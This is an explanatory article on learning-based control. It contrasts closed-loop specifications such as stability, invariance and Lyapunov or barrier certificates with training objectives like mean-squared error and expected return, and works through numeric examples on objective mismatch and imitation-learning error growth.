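# Specifications and training objectives in learning-based control

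## What is a closed-loop property, and how does it differ from a training objective?

Learning-based control is the branch of control engineering that uses data or trial runs to fit the rule for controlling a system, instead of having an engineer derive the rule by hand. The system may be a walking robot, a drone, a chemical reactor or a power grid. The rule is often a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that are set during training.

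Engineers can judge a learned controller by the quantity that training optimized, such as the average error of the network's outputs or the reward collected in simulation. They can also ask whether the machine under its control has a property that matters for its use, such as settling at its target or never leaving a safe range. A good score and the desired property often go together, but neither implies the other, for reasons that follow from their definitions.

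### Plant, controller and loop

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the plant will do. For a robot, these are positions and speeds; for a reactor, they are temperatures and concentrations. The controller is the rule that turns measurements into actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, the controller is called a policy.

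Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, describe feedback as a situation in which two changing systems influence each other. One of their examples is the centrifugal governor of a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, spinning balls fly apart and a linkage closes the throttle, which slows the engine and lets the balls fall back together. Because the engine's speed and the balls' motion affect each other, cause-and-effect reasoning becomes circular, and one has to analyse the system as a whole. A plant and a controller that influence each other in this way form a closed loop. In an open loop, the actions follow a fixed script and ignore the measurements. Feedback can hold an engine at constant speed under a changing load, but it can also cause oscillation or runaway.

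Suppose that time moves in steps, and that a function f gives the next state from the current state x and action u. Putting in a controller u = π(x) removes the action from the equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) = g(x(t)).

The function g is the closed loop. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on proving facts about neural controllers, starts from this equation. Stability and safety are properties of g, so one cannot determine them by studying the network π alone.

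A plant with a single number for its state is enough for most of what follows:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t).

With no action, the state moves 20% further from zero at every step. The controller u = −kx, with a constant k called the gain, turns this into x(t+1) = (1.2 − k) x(t). The state shrinks towards zero exactly when 1.2 − k, called the loop factor, lies between −1 and 1, which means k is between 0.2 and 2.2. If k is below 0.2, the controller is too weak to overcome the plant's drift, and if k is above 2.2, it overshoots zero by more at each step.

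### Stability and invariance

Take the target to be x = 0, and suppose that the loop rests there, so that g(0) = 0. The target is stable if the state stays as close to it as anyone likes, provided that it starts close enough:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

This definition allows the state to move around the target for ever. A pendulum without friction, hanging straight down, behaves that way: after a small push it swings a little, and goes on swinging. Asymptotic stability adds convergence:

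the target is stable, and there is an η > 0 such that |x(0)| < η implies x(t) → 0.

*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification...* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025), a paper on loops with a neural network as controller, uses this two-part definition. Both parts matter because convergence alone would allow a loop to drive the state far away before bringing it back.

How far from the target may the state start? The region of attraction is the answer, the set

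{x(0) : x(t) → 0 as t → ∞}.

For the running example with k = 0.3, the region of attraction is the whole line. If the motor can push no harder than 1 in either direction, the controller works as designed only up to |x| = 3.33. Further out, the motor pushes with its full force of 1 against a drift of 0.2x, and the two cancel at x = 5. The region of attraction shrinks to the interval between −5 and 5, and test runs that start at 1 or 2 do not show where it ends.

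Safety needs a different notion. A set C is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves:

x(0) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a safe loop as one that makes the chosen safe set forward invariant. It connects this definition to Leslie Lamport's 1977 distinction between two kinds of property in computer programs. A safety property means that bad things do not happen, and a liveness property means that good things eventually do. Invariance is a safety property, and asymptotic stability is a liveness property. A test can refute invariance by recording a single excursion from the safe set, but no finite recording can refute convergence, because the state might still come back, and no finite number of good runs can prove either property.

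Real plants are also subject to disturbances, such as gusts of wind. With a disturbance w(t) of size at most b, the running example becomes x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and exact convergence to zero can no longer be guaranteed. A specification can still require that the state never leave a given band under any disturbance within the bound. For k = 0.3, the band from −10b to 10b works, since the next state is at most 0.9 × 10b + b = 10b in magnitude. For k = 0.6, a band from −2.5b to 2.5b is enough.

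A specification is a condition that every closed-loop trajectory must satisfy, for stated sets of initial states and disturbances.

### Lyapunov and barrier conditions

Simulation cannot cover infinitely many initial states for infinitely many steps. A certificate is a function that avoids this problem by reducing a claim about all time to an inequality on its values over a single step.

For stability the certificate is a Lyapunov function V. In the discrete-time form that Li and colleagues use, S is a forward invariant set around the target, and

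V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x in S, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) for all x in S,

with κ greater than 0 and at most 1. The proof is short. Applying the last inequality t times gives V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)^t V(x(0)), which tends to zero, and V is zero only at the target. Åström and Murray compare V to energy: its level curves form closed contours around the target, and the state keeps moving to lower ones. If V merely never increases, as with the energy of the frictionless pendulum, the argument yields stability without convergence.

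That proof has a small gap because, on an unbounded region, a badly chosen V might approach zero while the state goes to infinity. Detailleur and colleagues rule this out by requiring V to lie between two functions of the distance from the target, both of which increase from zero without bound.

The conditions also assume the invariant set S, which V helps to construct. Li and colleagues take a box around the target and define S as the part of the box where V is below some level ρ. If, from every state in S, the next state lies in the box and V shrinks as required, then V stays below ρ and the next state is also in S. S is therefore forward invariant and lies inside the region of attraction, though it may be much smaller than that region.

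In the running example, V(x) = x² works because V(g(x)) = (1.2 − k)² V(x). With k = 0.3 the factor is 0.81, so κ = 0.19. To handle disturbances, Li and colleagues allow V to rise at each step by an amount that depends on the disturbance and never exceeds some ν, and they require ν/κ ≤ ρ. If V is at most ρ, its next value is then at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν, which is no more than ρ. Taking V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.1 and ν = b recovers the band of ±10b.

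Safety requires less. Describe the safe set by a function h that is positive or zero on C and negative outside it. The simplest discrete-time barrier condition, which *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies to robot motion, is

h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x) for all x in C, with 0 < α ≤ 1.

Applying the condition repeatedly gives h(x(t)) ≥ (1 − α)^t h(x(0)) ≥ 0, so the state never leaves C. The state may approach the boundary, but each step can use up at most a fraction α of the remaining margin. With α = 1 the condition becomes h(g(x)) ≥ 0, which is forward invariance, so every invariant set satisfies the condition for some α. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, state the equivalence for a version that excludes α = 1. It is worth including α =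 1 because that version misses loops that carry a state from the interior exactly onto the boundary.

In continuous time, a trajectory has to cross the boundary of C to leave, so checking the boundary is enough. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a set with a smooth boundary is invariant if and only if h is not decreasing anywhere on that boundary. In discrete time, all of C must be checked, because the state can jump from the interior to outside C without landing on the boundary. For example, let C be the interval from −1 to 1, and suppose a learned controller acts correctly at both ends but outputs u = 0.6 at x = 0.5. The next state is 1.2, which is outside C.

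*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) points out that every Lyapunov function yields a family of barrier functions, one for each of its levels. Ames and colleagues warn against relying on this when safety is the only goal, because a Lyapunov function also makes every smaller level set invariant, which rules out harmless movement inside C. For some allowed sets, no controller can keep the system inside from every starting state. The most that can be protected is then the viability kernel, the largest part of the set from which some controller can keep the system in the set forever. Finding V or h for a given loop is a separate and often hard problem.

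### What training measures

Suppose that an expert controller has produced N pairs of a state x_i and an action u_i, and that a network π is to imitate it. The usual objective is the mean-squared error,

(1/N) Σ (π(x_i) − u_i)²,

which training lowers. The same formula serves for a network that predicts the plant's next state, with predicted and observed states in place of the actions.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. At each step the program receives a reward r(t), and the return is the sum of the rewards over a run. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns robots that must reach a goal state, gives the standard objective, the expected discounted return:

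J = E[ Σ γ^t r(t) ], summed from t = 0.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps ahead counts about 0.5% as much as an immediate one. The E stands for an average over the random starting state, the plant's noise, and the policy's choices if it draws them at random. Control engineers usually write the same objective with costs, which are negative rewards, and minimise it.

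*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by researchers from both fields, explains that the reinforcement learning objective does not encode stability or constraints. A designer has to write them into the costs, and even then the closed loop may violate them during learning. The tutorial traces the fields' different priorities to the settings in which they developed. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators, where a fall does no damage and success is measured by a benchmark score. Control theory developed around physical machines, where a contribution typically needs a mathematical guarantee and stability takes priority over optimality. Optimality and stability can coincide, since under suitable conditions the optimal cost-to-go is itself a Lyapunov function.

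### Every trajectory against the average

A specification requires a property to hold from every starting state, under every disturbance, and for all time, whereas a training objective averages performance over a distribution, usually with a finite or discounted time horizon.

In program verification, a trace is the record of one execution, and a property is a set of allowed traces. A system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) contrasts this with optimality. One trace is enough to determine whether a robot reached its goal, but not whether it took the shortest route, because that depends on the other routes open to it. Such a requirement is called a hyperproperty. Expected return likewise depends on a population of runs. A single bad run violates a specification, but it has a weight of only one millionth in an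 average over a million runs, and a starting state that the training distribution never produces has no weight.

Knowing the average cost exactly may not tell us how the state behaves. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) shows that in random plants the expected cost per step may converge while the distribution of states keeps oscillating, because different distributions can have the same expected cost. The same can happen without randomness, as in the running example. At k = 2.2 the loop factor is −1, so a state that starts at 0.1 alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 for ever. If the cost is x², it is 0.01 at every step, but the state never converges.

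Specifications for random plants can also use averages, so the difference from a training objective is not just certainty versus probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) uses mean-square stability, which requires the expected squared distance from the target to tend to zero. The expectation is over the plant's noise, but convergence must hold from every starting state in some ball around the target, regardless of how starting states were sampled in training. The paper then estimates stability from finitely many samples, so its conclusion holds only with a certain probability.

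Conversely, a stable loop can score badly on an objective that rewards speed. With k = 0.21, the running example is stable, but its loop factor is 0.99, so the state takes about 230 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size.

### Two learners

Suppose the expert in the running example uses k = 0.3, and two learners imitate it from states spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Learner A learns k = 0.15 and learner B learns k = 0.6. At state x, a learner's action differs from the expert's by |(0.3 − k)x|, so the mean-squared error is (0.3 − k)² times the average of x², which is 0.1²/3, or about 0.0033.

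| Controller | Gain k | Loop factor | Mean-squared action error | State 50 steps after a start at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Learner A | 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.000075 | 1.15 |
| Learner B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0003 | less than 0.000000000001 |

A is unstable even though its error is a quarter of B's, while B settles faster than the expert. Under A, the state grows by 5% a step, which is slow enough for a short test to miss. Starting from 0.1, the state takes 48 steps to pass 1, and by then it is far outside the data used to measure the error.

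This happens because squaring discards the sign of an error, and here the sign determines whether the loop is stable. The stable range runs from 0.2 to 2.2, so the expert, at 0.3, has a margin of only 0.1 on the weak side but 1.9 on the strong side. A errs on the weak side, while B errs twice as far but on the strong side.

For controllers of the form u = −kx, a smaller error would have been enough to ensure stability, because an error below about 0.000033 forces k above 0.2. No such threshold exists if the learner can be any function. For example, a controller could copy the expert perfectly except within 0.001 of the target, where it outputs zero. Its mean-squared error is about 0.0000000003, some 250,000 times smaller than A's, but the target is unstable because the state grows by 20% a step inside that patch. The effect is slight, since the expert's rule takes over at the edge of the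 patch and a state that starts inside never gets more than 0.0012 from the target. This controller fails a specification that requires convergence but meets one that requires the state to stay within 0.002 of the target, so whether it is acceptable depends on which of the two the application needs.

### Two meanings of "architecture"

Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word architecture to mean network architecture, the form of the learned function: its layers, any memory, and the constraints built into it. For example, Detailleur and colleagues extend a method for proving stability from feedforward networks to a broader class that includes recurrent networks. Feedforward networks pass their input through a fixed series of layers and keep no memory, while recurrent networks have memory.

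Control engineers more often use "architecture" to mean how the whole system is divided into sensors, observers (components that estimate what the sensors do not measure), layers and controllers, and what passes between them. Changing this control architecture can matter as much as retraining. Vernade and colleagues give an example with the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. In one design, a fixed learned policy set the torque at each joint directly, and its performance dropped sharply when the experimenters halved the damping in the joints. In another design, a fixed learned policy chose the desired joint angles, and a separate adaptive controller at each joint computed the torques. These controllers compensated for the change in damping, so the policy could still steer the robot.

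The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose a base controller already known to stabilise the plant supplies −0.3x and the network supplies only v, so that u = −0.3x + v. If v is the output of learner A, −0.15x, the loop factor is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.75. The state diverged when this function controlled the plant by itself, but here the function makes the loop converge faster than it would with the base controller alone.

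## Does a model that predicts well lead to a controller that works?

Engineers often build a learned controller in two steps. They first fit a model of the plant by minimising its prediction error on recorded data, and then design a controller that works on the model. The prediction error contains no term for the controller.

A model that is exact on its data, but not for every state and action, can lead to a controller that fails. Suppose we record the plant of the running example while the controller u = −0.3x runs it. Every next state in the record is 0.9 times the last, so the model x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), in which the action has no effect, fits with zero error. A designer who trusted this model would switch the controller off, and the real state would grow by 20% a step. The usual remedy is to add random variation to the actions during recording, so that u no longer follows x exactly and only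 the true coefficients fit.

### Similar without feedback, different with it

Good data do not remove the problem entirely. Åström and Murray's textbook has a well-known example, which Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, and a software guide, JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, both rework. It concerns three plants in continuous time:

P1 = 100/(s + 1)

P2 = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

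P3 = 100/(s − 1)

These expressions are transfer functions. Setting s = iω gives the amplification and timing shift in the plant's response to a sine wave of frequency ω. The roots of the denominator are the plant's poles. A pole p contributes a term that grows or shrinks like e^(pt), so the plant is stable when every pole has a negative real part.

With a constant input of 1, the outputs of P1 and P2 both climb to 100 over a few seconds and never differ by more than 5. P2 differs from P1 only by two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each. JuliaControl adds noise to the response of P1 and notes that it would then be hard to tell which of the two models fits better. The output of P3 grows without bound under the same input.

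Now apply unity feedback, in which the input is the reference minus the output. The poles of the closed loop are the solutions of 1 + P(s) = 0. For P1 this is s + 101 = 0, and for P3 it is s + 99 = 0, so both loops are stable and settle within a few hundredths of a second. For P2 it is

s³ + 81s² + 1680s + 161,600 = 0.

By Routh's test, the roots of s³ + as² + bs + c all have negative real parts exactly when a, b and c are positive and ab > c. Here ab is 136,080, which is less than c, so the loop is unstable. Its poles are about −83.9 and 1.5 ± 43.9i, so it oscillates at seven cycles a second, and the oscillation doubles in size every half second.

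Feedback makes P2 unstable because of how the plant responds at about 41 radians per second. At that frequency its output lags half a cycle behind its input, so subtracting the output reinforces the input. The plant also amplifies the wave by a factor of 1.19, so the wave grows with each trip round the loop. A constant input barely excites that frequency, which is why the records without feedback look so alike. By contrast, P3's instability is conspicuous in a recording, but it is slow, and strong feedback easily overcomes it.

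Whether P1 is a good model of P2 therefore depends on the controller. If the feedback is multiplied by a gain k, Routh's test shows that the loop around P2 is stable for any positive k below 0.84. At k = 0.2, the response is reasonably damped, according to JuliaControl. An engineer who mistook P2 for P1 and chose a low-gain controller might never notice the mistake.

### A distance that takes feedback into account

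Control theorists have a measure of distance between plants that ranks these pairs correctly. Zames and El-Sakkary introduced the original version, the gap metric, to study robustness, according to *Feedback Control and the Arrow of Time* (2008). It represents each plant as the set of all input–output pairs the plant allows, and defines the distance between two plants as the sine of the largest angle between their sets. *Interpretations of the Gap Topology* (De Does and Schumacher, 1994) lists several equivalent definitions of the resulting notion of closeness. According to one, it is the weakest notion under which a small change in the plant always makes a small change in the closed loop.

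Vinnicombe's later version, the ν-gap, is easier to read. Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, give it as

δ(P, Q) = the largest value, over all frequencies, of |P − Q| / √((1 + |P|²)(1 + |Q|²)).

A side condition counts how often a related curve winds around a critical point, and if it fails, the gap is defined as 1. For P1 and P3 the fraction simplifies to 200/(ω² + 10,001), which peaks at 0.020. For P1 and P2 the gap is 0.888. The plain difference |P − Q| would be misleading here, since the standard measure of its peak, computed with JuliaControl, is 4.84 for P1 and P2 and infinite for P1 and P3. The denominator of the ν-gap corrects this by giving less weight to differences at frequencies where both plants amplify strongly, because feedback suppresses those differences.

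A theorem relates the ν-gap δ(P, Q) to the margin of a stable loop, defined as 1 divided by the largest factor by which the loop amplifies disturbances entering on either side of the controller. Every controller whose margin on P exceeds β also stabilises Q if and only if δ(P, Q) ≤ β. Unity feedback around P1 has a margin of 0.707. The gap from P1 to P3 is far smaller than this, so the theorem guarantees that the loop around P3 is stable. The gap from P1 to P2 is larger than the margin, so there is no guarantee for P2, and that loop is unstable. With a controller gain of 0.2, the margin on P1 is only 0.206, so there is still no guarantee for P2, but the loop is stable. A large gap means that some controller with a good margin on one plant will fail on the other, but not necessarily the controller the engineer has in mind.

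The ν-gap metric also applies only to linear plants that do not change over time, and computing it requires the true plant, which someone fitting a model does not have. Guerrero and colleagues instead estimate it from experiments. They feed the same input to the plant and the model, compare the outputs, and concentrate the next input on the frequencies where the normalised difference is largest. In simulations, including gas-turbine models, their estimates closely matched the exact values. The method covers plants with one input and one output, and its analysis leaves out measurement noise. The experimenter has to search for the worst frequency because it determines the ν-gap, whereas a training loss such as mean-squared error averages over the frequencies in the data.

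### Objective mismatch in reinforcement learning

Model-based reinforcement learning follows the same two steps with neural networks. Training maximises the model's accuracy, while the user wants reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) called this "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and measured how closely accuracy and reward are correlated.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Each model outputs a probability distribution for the next state, and training raises its log-likelihood, which is higher the more probability the model assigned to what happened. A planner tries many action sequences on the model, refines the best ones, carries out the first action and plans again. For each model, they recorded the mean reward over ten trials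 and the likelihood on three datasets: expert runs, data gathered during learning, and points spread over the whole range of states and actions.

| Data used to measure likelihood | Correlation with reward, cartpole | Correlation with reward, Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Gathered during learning | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Spread over all states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

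Even at the highest correlation, 0.59, likelihood accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. The near-zero correlation for Half-Cheetah on expert data comes from a set of models that splits into two clusters, which Lambert and colleagues relate to a failure early in learning that the robot could not recover from. The correlations also depend on the choice of validation data, and they rose somewhat when Lambert and colleagues computed likelihood on whole trajectories instead of shuffled single steps.

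A second experiment started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that a model can match another's likelihood and still earn a much lower reward. It gives little evidence of how often such models occur, because ordinary training does not search for them.

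There is a theoretical case for accurate models, and it is weaker than it looks. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a version of the "simulation lemma", which limits the error in a policy's predicted return to at most

√2 γ R √ε / (1 − γ)², plus a term that grows as the policy departs from the one that collected the data.

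Here R is the largest absolute reward and ε is the model's average error on the data, measured as a divergence between probability distributions. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, no return can exceed 100, and ε has to fall to about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to bring the first term down to 1. Few neural models of a robot will be that accurate. The second term also penalises the policy for improving on the old one.

### Remedies, and mixed results

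Wei and colleagues sort 46 papers on remedies into four families:

- Distribution correction reweights the data or the simulated runs, to allow for the difference between what the model was fitted on and what the new policy will encounter.
- Control-as-inference treats model fitting and policy choice as one problem of probabilistic inference.
- Value-equivalence, the most common family, requires only that the model give the right estimates of future return. One such method, VaGraM, which *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) reviews, rescales prediction errors using the slope of the estimated return.
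- Differentiable planning puts the planner inside the training procedure, so that the task's reward can adjust the model directly.

Lambert and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of giving less weight to data far from an expert trajectory. It helped on cartpole when data were scarce. Performance dropped when the data lay too close to the expert trajectory, because the planner strays into nearby states where the model was inaccurate. The method also needs the expert trajectory in advance, and having one already solves much of the problem.

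Later experiments have given mixed results. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the model's error on held-out data kept falling with further training, while the return could rise and then collapse. Predictions over several steps also kept improving, so measuring error over several steps does not solve the problem by itself. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the same planning procedure improved the algorithm TD-MPC2 but harmed another, MR.Q, although their models were about equally accurate.

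*Precision at Speed* (2026), a study of hydraulic excavators, found much less mismatch. It tested three models, each trained alongside a different control objective, under all three objectives. On ordinary targets all nine combinations had a mean error of about a centimetre, and the choice of model mattered only in the fastest regime. This fits the example of P1 and P2, where a gentle controller worked on either plant and the difference between the plants showed up under an aggressive one.

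### A prediction loss with a stability proof

The remedies above are meant to increase return, while Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) prove a result about stability in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*. They study latent models, in which an encoder compresses the plant's state x into a shorter list of numbers z and the model predicts how z changes. The controller chooses its actions from z alone.

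One common way to train such a model is a forward loss, which compares the predicted z with the encoding of the state that actually occurred. To see how this can fail, give the running example a second, stable state:

x₁(t+1) = 1.2x₁(t) + u(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + u(t).

If z is a single number, the encoder may keep x₂ and discard x₁. Then z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + u(t) holds exactly, and the forward loss is zero however far ahead the model predicts. But no choice of K in a controller of the form u = Kx₂ changes x₁'s growth factor of 1.2. Lutkus and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of unstable linear plants, some minimisers predict perfectly but are useless for control. Penalties that stop the encoder from shrinking everything to zero do not exclude these minimisers.

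A backward loss adds a decoder that turns the predicted z back into a full state, and compares that state with the true one. In the example with the inputs at zero, the squared error grows by a factor of 1.44 at every step if the encoder drops x₁, but shrinks by a factor of 4 if it drops x₂. If the two errors start out equal, then ten steps later the first is 38 times its initial size and the second has almost vanished. Over a long enough horizon, minimising the average error therefore requires the encoder to keep the unstable state.

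The theorem turns this into a guarantee for the real plant, under the following assumptions:

- The plant is linear, does not change over time, and can be stabilised by some controller.
- The encoder receives the full state, and z has room for every mode that does not decay by itself.
- The data start from random states in all directions and include random inputs.
- The prediction horizon is long enough, and the loss also gives enough weight to forward prediction and to keeping the encoder well scaled.
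- Training finds a global minimum of the loss.
- The designer picks, among controllers of limited gain, one that minimises the latent loop's worst-case amplification of disturbances.

The loss needs a long horizon. For plants in which the stable state feeds strongly into the unstable one, Lutkus and colleagues prove that if the model is trained with a one-step backward loss, no gain that stabilises the model also stabilises the plant. The required horizon depends on the true plant's equations, so an engineer who lacks them cannot calculate it in advance. The theorem supports using a long-horizon loss, but each trained controller still needs to be checked.

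The experiments use a simulated flexible arm with 20 sections and 40 state variables, which has one unstable way of bending when it stands upright. On the linear approximation of the arm, using four latent variables, none of the models trained with the backward loss gave a stabilising controller at horizons of up to 10 steps, but 39 of 40 did at 40 steps. The forward loss mostly failed at every horizon, although with one particular penalty it succeeded in most runs.

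On data from the full nonlinear arm, a linear latent model worked at a horizon of 20 steps but failed at 40, because by then the arm had fallen over in about half the recordings and no linear model could describe the motion. A neural-network model trained on the same data still worked. The horizon therefore has to be long enough to expose the instability and, for a linear model, short enough that the motion stays nearly linear. The assumption that training reaches a global minimum also matters in practice. When Lutkus and colleagues gave the linearised arm three unstable modes, none of 80 runs from a standard random start captured all three at any horizon. All 80 runs succeeded when they instead started the latent dynamics at the growth rate measured in the data and held them there for the first 500 training steps.

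## Does copying a good controller closely keep the loop stable?

Behaviour cloning needs no model of the plant. It trains a network to imitate the recorded actions of an expert, which may be a person or a slow but reliable algorithm. Training measures the network's error only in states that the expert visited. Once the network controls the plant, its own actions determine which states come next. A small mistake moves the plant slightly off the expert's path, to a state where the network had less training data and may make a larger mistake. Researchers call this compounding error.

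The learner with gain 0.15 in the running example failed in this way, but its plant was unstable on its own. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small mistakes need not die out even when the plant settles both by itself and under the expert.

### Exponential error on a stable plant

The theorem assumes conditions that look easy for the learner. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the records contain no noise. The plant is exponentially stable, both with no controller and with the expert in charge. This means that for any two runs x and x′, with actions u and u′,

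|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ Cρ^t |x(1) − x′(1)| + Σ Cρ^(t−k) |u(k) − u′(k)|, with ρ < 1,

so the effect of any past difference fades at a fixed rate.

Two errors need to be kept apart. The training error adds up, over the H steps of a run, the root-mean-square difference between the learner's action and the expert's in the states that the expert visits. The execution error is the extra cost when the learner runs the plant itself for H steps. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of plants and experts for which some learner achieves a training error of about ε, where ε shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. But for any learner that returns a "simple" policy, some member of the family makes the execution error at least

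C₂ × min(1.05^H ε, 1/(ML²)).

A simple policy is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that has the same distribution in every state. L limits how steep the function can be and M how curved. For a run of H steps, the factor 1.05^H is about 130 when H is 100 and about 17,000 when H is 200, but L and M cap the growth.

The proof uses two plants that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. The construction has a free parameter, and setting it to 0.4 gives the following pair, each with two state variables and two actions:

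Plant 1: x₁(t+1) = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, x₂(t+1) = −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂

Plant 2: x₁(t+1) = −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, x₂(t+1) = 0.2x₂ + u₂

Both plants settle at zero without control. The expert for plant 1 uses u₁ = −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0.6x₁, and the expert for plant 2 uses u₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. On its own plant, each expert brings x₁ to zero in one step and shrinks x₂ by a factor of five.

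Now suppose that these demonstrations all start with x₁ = 0. They look the same for both plants, because x₁ stays at zero and the expert's actions are u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. A linear learner can copy the −0.6 exactly, but the data don't determine its coefficient a on x₁. If the state ever leaves the line x₁ = 0, each step multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + a on plant 1 and by a − 0.9 on plant 2. Plant 1 is stable only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and plant 2 only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9. No value satisfies both, and the best compromise, a = −0.25, lets x₁ grow in magnitude by 15% a step on either plant. Applying no control would keep both plants stable, but it would not copy the expert.

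To push the state off the line, the full construction starts half the runs in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a curved function that no finite set of demonstrations determines exactly. The expert moves the state from there straight to zero, but the learner misses by roughly ε in the x₁ direction, and this error then grows.

The argument does not depend on how the learner processes its data, so the bound covers behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning from recorded runs, and methods that first infer the expert's goal, as long as they return a simple policy and cannot try it on the plant. It does not cover algorithms such as DAgger, which collect more demonstrations from the expert while learning. It also does not apply when the plant's dynamics are known, because the learner can then search only among policies that stabilise the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues prove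 that if the learned loop is itself exponentially stable, the execution error is at most a fixed multiple of the training error, regardless of the length of the run.

The result also applies only to continuous actions, where a network that outputs a motor torque, for example, almost never matches the expert's torque exactly. A program that imitates chess moves chooses from a finite list and can often match the expert exactly, and in such settings the error grows at most polynomially with the length of the run.

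### Richer policies and wider data

Simchowitz and colleagues also used the hard plant as a benchmark. The expert keeps one coordinate at zero, and each policy is scored by that coordinate's largest excursion. When an ordinary network was trained on squared error, its error on held-out demonstrations fell throughout training, but the excursions grew when it controlled the plant. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by refining random noise in stages, had smaller excursions. Action chunking, in which the policy produced 4 or 8 actions at a time and the plant carried them all out before the policy received another measurement, reduced them further. Random actions caused larger errors at first but did better than every learned policy over longer runs, because their effects on a stable plant die away.

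Chunking helps on a stable plant because an error can feed back only when the policy takes a new measurement, and the plant damps the error in the meantime. On an unstable plant, chunking does harm because the error grows between measurements. In the running example, an error in the first of eight actions is 3.6 times as large by the next measurement.

A one-dimensional plant shows why simple policies are at a disadvantage. Let x(t+1) = ±1.2x(t) + u(t), where the learner does not know the sign. With u = kx, the loop factor is k + 1.2 or k − 1.2, and one of these always has a magnitude of at least 1.2, so no single k stabilizes the loop for both signs. A policy that alternates between −1.2x and +1.2x brings the state to zero within two steps for either sign, and the state never exceeds 2.4 times its starting magnitude. A policy with memory can identify the sign from the first step and cancel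 the motion from then on. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss at each step also brings the state to zero eventually, though a run of wrong guesses can first drive it far away.

The diffusion policy helps in this benchmark even though the expert does the task in only one way, although robotics researchers usually justify such policies by the need to imitate people who do the same task in several ways. The benefit is limited, because Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for a broad class of random policies whose average action is smooth, the execution error still shrinks more slowly than the training error as demonstrations accumulate. If the plant may be unstable without the expert, the lower bound for every form of policy becomes a constant times 2^H ε, up to a fixed ceiling, provided that the plant has enough state variables (37 are enough for 50 steps).

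Better data can avoid the problem even for a simple policy. Suppose the expert stabilises the plant, and the states it visits at every step after the first are spread smoothly over a region with some width in every direction. Once the training error is small enough, the execution error of plain behaviour cloning then grows only in proportion to the length of the run, apart from a term for states near the edge of the region. In the two-plant example, a demonstration that started off the line would show whether the expert multiplies x₁ by −1.4 or by 0.9. Adding noise to the expert's actions is one way to get such data, and it helps for the same reason it helps when fitting a model of the plant.

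### Bounding the largest error

Behaviour cloning usually minimises an average error, but a bound on the largest error is much more useful for stability. Suppose that in the running example a network copies the expert u = −0.3x with an error of at most e in every state. Its action is −0.3x + d with |d| ≤ e, so the copying error d has the same effect on the loop as a gust of wind of that size. In the long run the state stays within 10e of the target, as it does with disturbances of up to e. More generally, if the loop remains stable when the expert's actions are disturbed by up to a given amount, it also remains stable under a copy whose error never exceeds that amount.

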